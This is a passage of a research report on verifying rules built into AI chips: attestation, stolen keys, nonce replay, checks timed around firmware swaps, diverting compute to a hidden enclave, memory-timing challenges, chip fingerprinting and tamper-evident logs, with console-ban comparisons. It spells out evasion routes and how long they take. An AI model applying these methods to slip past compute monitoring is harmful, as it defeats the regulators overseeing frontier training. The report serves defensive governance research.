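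How many reports an operator could fake with one stolen key depends on what the regulator checks. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the vendor's certificate ties an attestation key to the identity number of the processor it came from. If the regulator of the 100,000-chip fleet checks only that each report comes from genuine hardware, one stolen key could sign reports for the whole fleet. If the regulator also keeps a register of identity numbers and expects a report from each, 100,000 reports under one number would be obvious, and the operator would have to steal many keys.

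The vendor can also revoke a stolen key, but Sakurai warns that this may take time even after somebody has reported the theft.

### How far the attacks reached NVIDIA's chips

Chuang and colleagues ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, on an NVIDIA chip outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation check. They obtained a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They don't describe taking a key from an NVIDIA chip.

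This worked because the AI chip depends on the main processor. Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that the H100 has its own identity and attestation key, but software in the main processor's enclave is supposed to request the H100's report and can bundle it with the processor's own. With a stolen Intel key, the researchers could forge the main processor's report and bundle it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a chip somewhere else.

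The 2025 attacks would also be harder to repeat on the AI chip itself. They all targeted memory separate from the processor, and an H100's memory is inside the same package as its computing circuits. No one has published an attack that steals keys from an NVIDIA chip, but that is fairly weak evidence that the keys are safe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. This makes any flaws harder for researchers to find.

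### The case for the defence

Enclaves have a better record than this list of attacks suggests. Vendors have repaired many of the software flaws, and an attestation can show whether a machine has the repair, unless someone holds a root secret or a stolen key. Intel and AMD had not promised protection against the physical attacks, but some of the companies that use enclaves were less careful in their claims. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), a copy of an Ars Technica article, counts more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about enclaves were confusing, misleading or false. It also quotes a security veteran named Moore, who was surprised that vendors exclude physical access "when it's the entire point." He is right in the case of a regulator who wants to control what an owner does with its own chip, because the owner has physical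 access to it.

Most users can deal with the exclusion by choosing who holds the machine. The engineer's essay argues that a physical attack in a well-run data centre is "loud" because somebody has to bring equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, and any of the people involved might talk. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign certificates for the machines it holds, so that a customer can reject a report from a machine that an attacker holds. According to the essay, every cryptocurrency network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so.

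These remedies help a regulator only if the organisation that holds the chips is honest. An AI developer could sign valid certificates for chips in its own data centre and then attack those chips. *Attestable Audit* recommends a neutral host and suggests cloud companies. That could work for a developer that rents its chips. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as renting out computing power, so they would not be neutral about rules that bind them.

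The strongest point for the defence is scale. An attack that works on one chip may be impractical on 100,000, because each of the physical attacks has to be repeated on every machine. The work may still be manageable for a determined operator. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 12,500 servers of eight, and that taking the attestation key from each server's main processor takes the 15 minutes reported for TEE.fail. One technician would need 3,125 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, and ten technicians would need about two months. The equipment is reusable, so it would cost almost nothing per chip. This calculation leaves out the time to open and restart the servers, and it covers the main processors' keys, not the AI chips' own. But it suggests that labour and equipment would not stop a large developer, for whom the greater risk is that a technician tells somebody.

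### What remains to be built

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a table of unsolved problems that gives a fair idea of how far AI chips are from resisting their owners. For security features inside the chip, it lists four tasks:

- **Vetted designs.** Engineers need to develop open-source hardware for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing that many parties have examined.
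- **Proof of manufacture.** Given a scan of a finished chip and the published design, inspectors need a way to check that the two match.
- **Proof of use.** Even on trustworthy hardware, a checker must be able to tell what a program does when its author has tried to disguise it.
- **Adoption.** Chip makers have to put the designs into leading AI chips.

In a second table, the same report says that on-chip features could offer the most transparency about how a chip is used but face "severe security challenges", such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. It also says states could probably get round both on-chip checks and external monitoring devices until research has made substantial progress.

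Gloria Z also considers auditing hardware the biggest problem, but is more hopeful that companies will solve it. Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to assure customers that their data is private, so they have a commercial reason to improve them. This argument seems right for software flaws and better auditing, but it is weaker for physical attacks, because customers who worry about those can choose a host they trust. Intel's move to weaker memory encryption on servers suggests that buyers wanted capacity more than protection from whoever holds the machine.

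Some researchers are working on hardware that would resist tampering by its owner. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, which plans a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing such a chip tends to destroy the key. The signing chip alone is a four-year programme, and a complete enclave built on the same principles still needs a feasibility study.

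## What do console bans and licence check-ins show about catching offline cheating?

Game consoles have long enforced rules against their own owners. A modern console checks that a game carries the right signature before running it, and can do this without contacting the maker. Owners who want to play copied games modify the console or plug in a device that imitates a genuine cartridge. The maker can't see this while the console is offline. It usually finds out when the owner goes online to play against other people or download something, and it usually responds by banning the console from its online services.

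### The Xbox 360 bans of 2009

In November 2008, Microsoft warned owners of modified Xbox 360 consoles that they would permanently lose access to its online service, Xbox Live. A year later it carried out the threat on a large scale. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) reports that the company confirmed banning "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members but refused to say how many.

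Kotaku attributes the widely repeated figure of up to one million to the magazine InformationWeek, not to Microsoft. Marc Whitten, who ran Xbox Live, rejected it in a GamesBeat interview, *Microsoft’s Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*, saying "It wasn't a million people." The Register thought another number circulating online, about 600,000, was reasonable because it came to 3% of the membership. But 200,000 or 400,000 would fit the words "a small percentage" just as well, so the 600,000 is a press estimate with no known basis. Microsoft gave only the size of the service and a denial of the highest figure.

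Microsoft also said little about its evidence. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that Microsoft's terms of service let it send software to any connected console to look for modifications. The Independent's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players* links the crackdown partly to people who were playing *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* online before its release, so some players may have given themselves away.

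According to Game Developer, a banned Xbox 360 could still play pirated discs offline. Microsoft had only taken away online access, which owners also wanted. Many owners then sold their consoles, a trade that eWeek's *Banned Xbox 360 Consoles Find Home on eBay, Craigslist* described within days. EFF took the number on sale as a sign that Microsoft had banned many consoles.

### Why makers ban in waves

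The Escapist's *Microsoft Bans up to One Million Xbox Live Accounts* called the 2009 bans part of an annual November sweep. The usual explanation for banning in waves is that the delay hides how the maker detects modified consoles. Suppose a hacker changes two things in a console's software, and the maker can detect one of them. If the maker bans consoles overnight, the hacker can test each change on a separate console and learn by the next day which one to fix. If the maker records the modified consoles and waits until November to ban them, the same test could take a year. Meanwhile, more people install the modification, and the maker bans them in the same wave.

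Timing can also make a ban hurt more. The law firm Abington IP, which took up the banned owners' cause, complained that Microsoft had "conveniently" waited for the release of *Modern Warfare 2*, according to MTLR's *Microsoft Bans ‘Modded’ XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009).

A chip regulator could also wait, as console makers do, but the delay would do more harm. A console maker that waits a year loses some game sales. An AI developer could train a frontier model in that time, and a later ban would not undo the training.

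### Nintendo's bans and the people they hit by mistake

Nintendo's evidence is better documented, because a hacker known as SciresM worked out in 2018 how its Switch console gets permission to go online. According to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is "Unstoppable"*, every Switch leaves the factory with its own certificate, so Nintendo can tell which console is making a request. A game bought as a download comes with a signed ticket containing the console's ID and the buyer's account. A pirated download can't have a valid ticket for the console it runs on. SciresM concluded that Nintendo could detect such copies perfectly, but Nintendo sees the ticket only if the console connects.

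Cartridges provide weaker evidence. Each has its own identifier, which any copy shares. If Nintendo sees one identifier on two consoles at once, it can tell that somebody has made a copy but not which owner is using it.

In May 2025, shortly before the Switch 2 went on sale, Fortune (2025) reported a new user agreement under which Nintendo might make a tampered device "permanently unusable in whole or in part." The first bans came within 12 days of the launch. Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* (2025) describes owners who lost online access after using the Mig Flash, a cartridge that can hold many copied games. Some said they had copied only games they owned. The article relies on the owners' own posts and gives no count of bans from Nintendo.

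Nintendo does not seem to have used its new right to disable consoles completely. *Switch 2 users report online console bans after running personal game "backups"* found no reports of this. It noted that Mig Flash users could protect themselves by never going online, but they would then lose the same services that a ban would take away.

Some of the people Nintendo banned had done nothing wrong. PC Gamer's *Nintendo banned a Switch 2 user for playing second-hand games* describes a Switch 2 owner who bought used games on Facebook Marketplace, updated them and found the console banned the next day. CGMagazine's *Nintendo Switch 2 Console Gets Banned For Unknowingly Using “Copied” Games* quotes the buyer as saying that somebody had copied the cartridges before selling them, and that Nintendo bans both parties in such cases. Nintendo lifted the ban after the buyer supplied proof of purchase.

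A ban also stays with the console when its owner sells it. Android Authority's *The secondhand Switch 2 market is already a minefield of bricked consoles* (2025) describes a buyer who saved $50 on a used Switch 2 and discovered the ban while setting it up at home. Notebookcheck reports a similar case where the seller was Walmart.

A new wave of bans began on 5 September 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo bans Switch 2 consoles despite owners avoiding pirated games*, and this time many owners said they had used only genuine games. Gear Live (2026) lists cases in Japan, Indonesia, China, Europe and the United States. The owners had seen a code that, according to Nintendo's *Error Codes* page, means a permanent ban for breaking the user agreement. Several consoles were nevertheless back online within days. Some owners said Nintendo's support staff had blamed a server error, but the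 company had made no public statement by 7 September, when GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* appeared.

### Why a ban count can't give the evasion rate

A ban count includes only consoles that connected and that the maker identified as modified. If every ban is correct, the count is a lower bound on the number of modified consoles. The mistaken bans of September 2026 suggest that this condition can fail.

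The Xbox 360 ban count gives only a lower bound on the number of modified consoles. GamesBeat says that more than two thirds of owners used Xbox Live. For a rough calculation, suppose that 20 million of 30 million consoles connected, and that the 600,000 bans reported in the press were all correct. Estimating the evasion rate would still require knowing what share of the modified consoles on Xbox Live Microsoft missed, and what share of the offline consoles were modified.

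| Modified consoles detected on Xbox Live | Share of offline consoles modified | Total modified | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 600,000 | 2% |
| All | 3% | 900,000 | 3% |
| All | 20% | 2.6 million | 9% |
| Half | 20% | 3.2 million | 11% |

The percentages in the second column are invented, but a high percentage is plausible because anyone who had modified a console had a good reason to keep it offline, especially after Microsoft's warning in 2008. Connected consoles are therefore a biased sample, and checking more of them would not correct the bias.

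The same bias affects trends. After a first wave of bans, other owners learn to disconnect. If the maker bans fewer consoles the next year, people may be copying less, or they may have become more careful.

### Compulsory check-ins

A console maker can try to keep players from staying offline by making games unplayable unless the console connects regularly. Microsoft planned to require the Xbox One to contact its servers at least once every 24 hours. On 6 June 2013, Microsoft (2013) presented the permanent connection as a benefit to players and wrote that "every Xbox One owner has a broadband connection." Thirteen days later, Microsoft (2013) dropped the requirement, saying that customers wanted to lend and resell their discs and to play offline for as long as they liked. TechSpot also mentions heavy criticism and competition from Sony, which had won over players by listing restrictions the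 PlayStation 4 would not have. The Xbox One was not yet on sale, so the plan produced no evidence about whether daily check-ins reduce copying.

In 2010 the publisher Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed II* and other PC games with an online check that needed a constant connection to its servers. Within days, an attack on the servers locked out some paying customers. People with cracked copies, which had the check removed, did not need the servers. Ubisoft later said the requirement had clearly reduced piracy, but it gave no figures. By 2012 it had gone back to a single online activation at installation.

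### The Xbox One's twelve years

Without the daily check-in, an Xbox One needed to connect only once, during set-up, and after that the copying rule depended on the console's own hardware. Hackers eventually broke into other consoles of the same generation, but Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* dates the first successful attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM to 2026, 12 years after the console's release. The boot ROM is the unchangeable code that runs first when the console starts.

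The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the attack, called Bliss, at a conference in March. It requires physical access to the console and disturbs the processor's voltage, as some of the attacks on secure enclaves did. Gaasedelen first had to develop new tools to observe what the hardware was doing, according to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The attack gives control of the console from the moment it starts. Microsoft can't repair the flaw in consoles it has already sold, but the attack works only on the original model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) describes it as impractical for widespread use.

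This Xbox design held for twelve years, which is probably the best evidence that a mass-produced device can enforce a rule against its owner for a long time. Microsoft's engineers had set out to improve on earlier Xbox consoles, and one of them, Tony Chen, explained their methods in a public talk in 2019 (Pure Xbox, 2026). The design therefore survived for years after outsiders had learned a good deal about it. Twelve years would also cover much of an AI chip's working life.

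But as with NVIDIA's mining limiter, the record covers only attacks that somebody made public, and TechSpot calls Bliss only the first "public, reproducible breach" of the console's hardware defences. Hobbyists also had little to gain from breaking in, since those who wanted to play copied games could choose a console that was easier to hack. An AI developer might gain the use of thousands of expensive chips, so a slow attack could be worth its while even if no console owner would bother with it.

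### What an expiring chip licence would add

An expiring chip licence, as in the usage allowance, would require AI chips to check in. The comparison with consoles holds as long as the rule on the chip still works, because the regulator would then expect a renewal request from every chip in use, and a missing request would be a clue. Besides looking for suspects among the chips that connect, as a console maker does, the regulator could look among those that have stopped connecting.

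Suppose the regulator has a list of the 100,000 chips in the fleet, and 4,000 of them stop asking for licences. The operator shows inspectors that 3,500 of these are broken or in storage. At most 500 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, can be running without asking for licences. This maximum is an improvement on a ban count, which gives only a minimum.

However, it is a maximum for only one kind of evasion, because it leaves out unlocked chips whose operator keeps sending requests. The requests in Petrie's main design are also anonymous, so the regulator could count them but could not tell which chips had stopped sending them or refuse a licence to a particular stolen chip. The 2024 version uses chip IDs, which would let the regulator do both but give the operator less privacy.

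The comparison between consoles and AI chips fails once somebody has broken the rule. Microsoft and Nintendo could punish people who had already modified their consoles, because many of them still wanted to play online. An AI developer that has unlocked its chips can train a model on its own internal network. It needs nothing from the regulator, though it might still want the chip maker's updates and technical support.

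Among 20 million console owners, some will always be careless enough to go online with a modified machine. A regulator may be dealing with only a few dozen developers, each with professional security staff, and could go for years without catching anyone even if several were cheating. These developers are also rich enough to keep two sets of chips, one that never connects and is unlocked, and another that renews its licences on time and would make the developer look compliant.

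Honest owners would face some of the same problems as console owners. A company that bought used AI chips might find that the regulator refused to license them because of something the previous owner did. The regulator could prevent this by publishing the IDs of blocked chips, so buyers could check before paying.

A server failure would do more damage. If chips renew their licences twice a day, an outage of more than 12 hours at the regulator would stop every compliant chip, while any unlocked ones kept running. Longer licences would make outages less harmful but would also give an operator more time to compute after the regulator refused to renew.

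## What does attestation on demand prove, and what does it miss?

On-demand attestation lets a regulator query a chip about the firmware and software it is running. The chip sends nothing between requests, so the operator keeps much of the privacy it would have if the chip never sent reports.

### One request, step by step

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs most of the procedure for NVIDIA's H100. The party that checks the answer is called the verifier. On the H100 it is normally the customer's own software, but a regulator could make the same checks from a distance:

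1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip gathers its measurements. The H100 reports 64 of them, each covering one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
3. The chip signs the nonce and the measurements with its attestation key. It derives this key from a secret that NVIDIA burned into it at the factory, combined with measurements of its start-up firmware.
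4. The verifier checks that the report contains the right nonce and a valid signature. The public key for this check comes from the chip's certificate. A chain of five certificates leads back to NVIDIA, and an online NVIDIA service confirms that none of them has been revoked.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of approved values, known as golden measurements. A single mismatch means that the chip fails.

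NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier learns from the attestation result: the chip's model and identity number, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure boot and debugging functions are on. The result doesn't show what the chip is computing, how busy it is or where it is. The privacy risk is therefore low, although the identity number lets a regulator link one chip's reports over time. Some schemes avoid this by proving only that a chip belongs to an approved group.

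If the rule is in the firmware, as in Petrie's 2024 design, a pass shows that the chip started with an approved version, unless someone has stolen the key. Nobody has to visit the data centre to check. A pass proves much less for the 2025 design, which builds the rule into the circuits, because an operator could physically alter the security blocks without changing the firmware, and every measurement would still match.

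### Why the nonce must be unpredictable

Without a nonce, an operator could record one good answer and keep giving it to the regulator. WhatsApp's system for processing private messages with AI had this flaw before its launch, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). The system's attestation contained no random value from the user's phone, so an attacker who had once broken into an enclave could have saved its report and connection keys, then posed as a genuine enclave indefinitely. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, now puts a random number from each connection into the report.

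A predictable nonce gives little more protection than no nonce. In *Chip and Skim*, Bond and Choudary (2012) found that some payment terminals and cash machines generated the bank-card standard's "unpredictable number" from counters, timestamps or home-made formulas. A criminal with brief access to a card could record its answers to numbers a terminal would use later, then replay them at that terminal. In the bank's records, this fraud looked the same as card cloning, even though nobody had extracted the card's key.

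An operator could do the same with an AI chip. The operator would run the approved firmware just long enough to collect signed answers, then install firmware without the rule and send the stored answers when the regulator asked for them. Suppose the regulator checks each chip daily and the chip can sign one answer per second. If the nonce is a simple counter, the operator can collect a year's answers in about six minutes. If it is a random 16-bit number, collecting answers for all 65,536 possible values takes about 18 hours. With 128 random bits, a year of collecting would cover about one in 10<sup>31</sup> of the possible values, so the stored answers would be useless.

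A nonce proves only when the chip signed the report. *RFC 9334*, an attestation framework from the IETF, an internet standards body, points out that a device may have produced the measured values long before it signed them, for example at startup. A report signed this morning may therefore describe the chip as it was last month.

### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement covers only the components its designers chose to include. Auditors at Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system, eight of them serious, and several involved something the measurement left out. The enclave loaded some of its settings after the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have made it run hostile code and still pass attestation. It also accepted an unmeasured description of the machine's hardware, which could have exposed protected memory. Users' phones relied on the firmware to report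 which security updates it had, instead of checking AMD's signed certificate.

Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems were implementation mistakes rather than basic flaws in enclaves, which seems fair. But Meta wanted its attestation to convince people and paid outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. An operator trying to escape a chip rule would look for the same vulnerabilities and keep them secret, so a regulator would have to pay for its own search.

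NVIDIA's attestation can miss a modified driver. In a developer forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver on a machine with a Hopper chip. A reply explained that the chip signs measurements of its own firmware, including firmware that the driver loads onto it, but that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the driver directly and leaves that to the main processor's attestation. A rule that depended partly on the driver, as NVIDIA's mining limit did, could therefore fail on a chip that passes attestation.

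Attestation can also miss flaws in approved software. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes attestation standards, argues in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that a software measurement is meaningful only when tied to something real, such as an audit of the code. For example, a list of approved versions compiled from NVIDIA's signed releases would have included the faulty 2021 driver, which lacked the full mining limit.

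### Changes between checks

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes how a device can misbehave between checks and pass every one. (TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use".) In its example, malicious software on a networked electricity meter changes the readings, erases itself just before the next check and returns afterwards. Random timing doesn't necessarily help, because the request travels through the device's ordinary connection, where the malicious software can detect it before the check begins.

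On an AI chip, the operator controls that connection and also decides how quickly to reply. If the regulator allows 24 hours for an answer, the operator can reinstall the approved firmware, restart the chip, answer and switch back. A deadline of a few seconds would leave no time for a restart. But honest operators would also miss that deadline if their chips were under repair or disconnected, so the regulator would need a way to tell them from operators who were cheating.

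As a remedy, De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built a small circuit that records when the device's program memory last changed. The device includes this time in its signed answer, so the verifier learns how long the current software has been in place. If the last change came minutes after a request, the regulator could ask why. The design adds little hardware, but it is for simple controllers with about 64 kB of memory. Nobody has shown that it works on an AI chip, which has far more software and several processors that load their own firmware.

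### Who vouches for the keys?

The verifier accepts a report because NVIDIA has certified the key that signed it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify keys can also produce valid reports for any measurements they like, without owning a chip. She considers this the hardest part of the hardware to accept. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, the company also runs the service that supplies the golden measurements and the one that lists revoked certificates.

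The factory is another weak point. The IETF warns that if a manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, each key has to exist unencrypted at some point, and some factories protect it with little more than locked doors. If the chip generates its own key pair, the private key never leaves it, but the factory still has to make sure that the public key it certifies is the chip's and not one an attacker has substituted.

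A US regulator enforcing a domestic rule could probably accept trusting NVIDIA, which has a lot to lose and is subject to US courts. Under a treaty between the United States and China, however, China would have to trust an American company that the US government might pressure. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust by requiring keys from several parties. A regulator could also keep its own list of approved measurements, but it would depend on NVIDIA to explain what each firmware version does as long as the firmware is closed-source.

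### Chips that never answer

Attestation provides evidence about a chip only if the regulator queries that chip. The regulator can use a register to see which listed chips haven't responded, but it can't query a smuggled chip that isn't listed.

Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes extending attestation from single chips to whole data centres. An operator would combine reports from its processors, AI chips and network equipment with tamper-evident security cameras and records of who entered, and outsiders could check all of it. That would make it harder to hide unregistered chips inside a declared building, though not in an undeclared one. Much of the technology exists as separate parts, but Aarne says there are no precise standards yet, and without them governments can't require such a system.

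Some registered chips will also fail for innocent reasons. If 0.1% of honest chips gave a false failure, a full check of the 100,000-chip fleet would wrongly flag 100 of them. Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad signal can condemn hardware worth millions, and that the largest AI clusters need almost every component working. If a regulator switched off every chip that failed, an ordinary software bug could do a lot of damage, but ignoring failures because most were bugs would make the checks pointless.

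### The other workload on the same machine

A chip can pass its attestation and still do undeclared work. The software that manages a server can run several enclaves, each sealed off from the others. Gloria Z observes that an operator could have one enclave attest to an approved AI model while a second runs something else. Operators can also reassign an AI chip from one enclave to another, so the chip might run the approved model in the morning and a secret training job in the afternoon.

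She gives an example. A data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and its reports make every chip look fully occupied with approved work. In fact the operator diverts 1% of the computing power, equal to 100 chips. These perform 100 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship supported her work, is 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The time needed to reach it is

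10<sup>24</sup> / 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

Her own rough figure is about 100 days. The time shrinks in proportion as the operator diverts more:

| Share of 10,000 chips diverted | Operations per second | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10<sup>16</sup> | About 3.2 years |
| 1% | 10<sup>17</sup> | About 116 days |
| 10% | 10<sup>18</sup> | About 12 days |

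These times assume that the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the 1% diversion would take about 290 days. The margin for error is still very small, because 32 chips running at full speed would reach the threshold in a year, and they would be only 0.03% of the fleet of 100,000. No attestation scheme in use today could account for a fleet's work that precisely.

The gap matters less for the usage allowance, which counts every operation on the chip, whichever enclave it belongs to, so a second workload would also draw on it. Rules about which models a chip may run, or whether it may train at all, lack this protection.

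### Random challenges and recomputation

A regulator could look for hidden work by checking what is in a chip's memory. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tested this on an H100. The researchers filled 60 GB of the chip's 80 GB of memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, they sent it fresh nonces (numbers used only once) and asked for a calculation that used both the nonces and the stored data. If the data had been moved to the main computer's memory to make room for something else, the chip had to fetch it over a slower connection. The answer then took over 350 milliseconds longer, a gap that was easy to see in 550 measurements. Running a language model too large for the remaining space pushed out part of the data and caused a detectable delay.

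This test is attractive because it relies on the speed of the hardware and needs no trusted firmware, keys or enclave. But the operator loses three quarters of the chip's memory for as long as the checks continue, and a secret job small enough to fit in the other 20 GB would go undetected. The researchers also didn't measure how often the test would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. Gloria Z mentions a version that wastes less memory by using the approved model itself as the stored data. The chip has to keep the model in memory anyway, and a chip that had swapped it for another couldn't answer in time.

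The same researchers tried puzzles that keep part of the chip busy all the time. Other work on the chip slows the answers, so late answers reveal that work. But the puzzles used considerably more power than the memory test and slowed legitimate work.

Recomputation checks what the operator says its chips have done. The operator declares each job, giving the model, input and output in a scrambled form that it can't change later. An auditor picks some jobs at random, reruns them, perhaps inside an enclave so the data stays private, and compares the results. If 1% of the declared jobs were false, 300 random picks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one.

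Attestation on demand can't reveal a job that the operator never declared. It becomes more useful if the operator must also account for all of its chips' time. To hide a secret training run, the operator would then have to invent jobs or exaggerate real ones to fill the missing hours, which recomputation could expose. Gloria Z notes that researchers have tried enclave-based checks with a small model on a main processor, but not yet with frontier models in commercial use. She lists a tight limit on undeclared computing among the problems without a settled solution.

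### Identifying a chip without a key

To guard against stolen keys, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies a chip by its physical traits rather than by a key. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, even if they share a design. The researchers' program makes a chip's many processing units race to read and increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as the fingerprint.

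The program also takes a seed, a number that changes the delays in the race, so each seed gives the same chip a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, somebody runs the program with many random seeds and stores the results. Later, the regulator sends one of those seeds and compares the chip's response with the stored result. As with a nonce, the operator must not be able to guess the seed, or it could collect the response in advance. The researchers want to use this method in location checks based on signal delay, where a decoy with a stolen key might otherwise respond in place of a chip that had moved.

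The researchers tested the method on 24 NVIDIA H200 chips rented from a cloud service. On each chip, they ran the program ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip from a single run 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

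This is a promising result from a very small test. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 misidentified chips in a fleet of 100,000, and the rate might be higher in a fleet that large because more chips would resemble each other. Tee and Happel say further work must establish whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, and whether an operator could simulate a chip quickly enough to pass the check without having the chip. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an operator who had beaten the known ones would still risk being caught by a new one.

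Registration would also take time. A regulator that checked a chip every day for five years without reusing a seed would need about 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the test, registering each chip would take nearly 12 hours before it could be sold. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes a similar proposal for rented chips, combining a fingerprint of the individual chip with a test of its model and a rough check of its location. Neither method replaces the rest of attestation, because a matching fingerprint shows only that the regulator has reached a particular chip. The regulator would still need a trustworthy measurement of the firmware running on it. Unless the regulator registers the chips itself, it also has to trust the maker's record of the fingerprints, much as it now trusts the maker's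 keys.

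## What can a tamper-evident log kept on the device show later?

Attestation describes a chip at the moment someone asks, but a log could also cover the months between requests. The chip, or a component sealed in with it, would record the chip's activity in a form that reveals deletions and alterations, and keep the record until an inspector collects it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* points out that today's commercial AI chips, including the H100, have no sealed logging. But the methods for building such a log are decades old.

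### A log with three entries

A hash is a short number calculated from a piece of data. With a good hash function, any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can find other data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash however large the data is.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. For example, a chip might record its hours of use on each of three days. A toy hash function could multiply the previous entry's hash by 7, add three times the day's hours, and keep the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous hash counts as zero.

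| Entry | Hours of use | Hash | Hash if Tuesday becomes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Tuesday | 24 | 92 | 32 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 62 | 42 |

If the operator changes Tuesday's 24 hours to 4, the entry no longer matches its hash of 92. Correcting that hash to 32 breaks the link to Wednesday's entry, and correcting Wednesday's entry changes the final hash from 62 to 42. An inspector who knows that the final hash should be 62 will notice the change.

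If someone alters a hash-chained log and recomputes the hashes, the log will look consistent to an inspector who doesn't know the original final hash. To make such changes detectable, either someone else must hold the latest hash or the device must protect it with a key.

### Keys that the device erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a key that changes after every entry:

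1. When the log starts, the device and the regulator share a secret key.
2. For each entry, the device uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce the right code without that key.
3. The device puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key.
4. It erases the old key.

key for entry *j* + 1 = H(key for entry *j*)

Suppose an attacker takes over the device after entry 500 and finds key 501. The attacker can write false entries from then on, but can't calculate key 500 from key 501. The regulator kept the first key and can calculate all the others, so it can detect any change to the first 500 entries. The device also encrypts each entry separately, which lets the regulator give an auditor the keys to some types of entry and withhold the rest.

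Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't prevent someone from deleting a log, but can reveal the deletion if the device eventually makes contact with the regulator. They also note that an attacker who takes over the device controls everything it logs from then on.

That second limit is serious for AI chips. The method suits a device that works correctly until somebody breaks into it, such as an electronic wallet. An AI chip's operator could attack it from the day of delivery, before it has recorded anything important. The protected part of the log might then cover only the chip's first hour.

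A log also can't include work that its recorder didn't detect, such as work done on an undeclared chip or work that bypassed the recorder. The cryptography protects entries against later changes, but it doesn't show whether they were accurate when recorded.

### Checking one entry without reading the rest

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assumed that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start, a more pessimistic assumption that fits AI chips better. In their design, auditors collect signed copies of the log's latest hash over time and demand proof that the versions of the log agree.

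Checking a long chain is slow, and proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. The device hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. In a log of eight entries, an auditor can check one entry against the root with three other hashes: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the log. Doubling the log adds one more hash, so a log of 80 million entries needs about 27, and the proof in their prototype took up 3 KB.

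An operator can also use the tree to prove that today's log still contains everything in an earlier version. If an auditor collects a root in June and the operator then rewrites the log from March onward, the operator can't produce this proof for the June root.

The auditor sees one entry and a few hashes, which helps privacy. But a hash hides an entry only if the entry is hard to guess. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hash of a single word or word fragment from an AI model's output. The model has only about 200,000 to choose from, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. An entry that records a whole number of hours per day is even easier to guess, because it has just 25 possible values. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it makes the entry too hard to guess.

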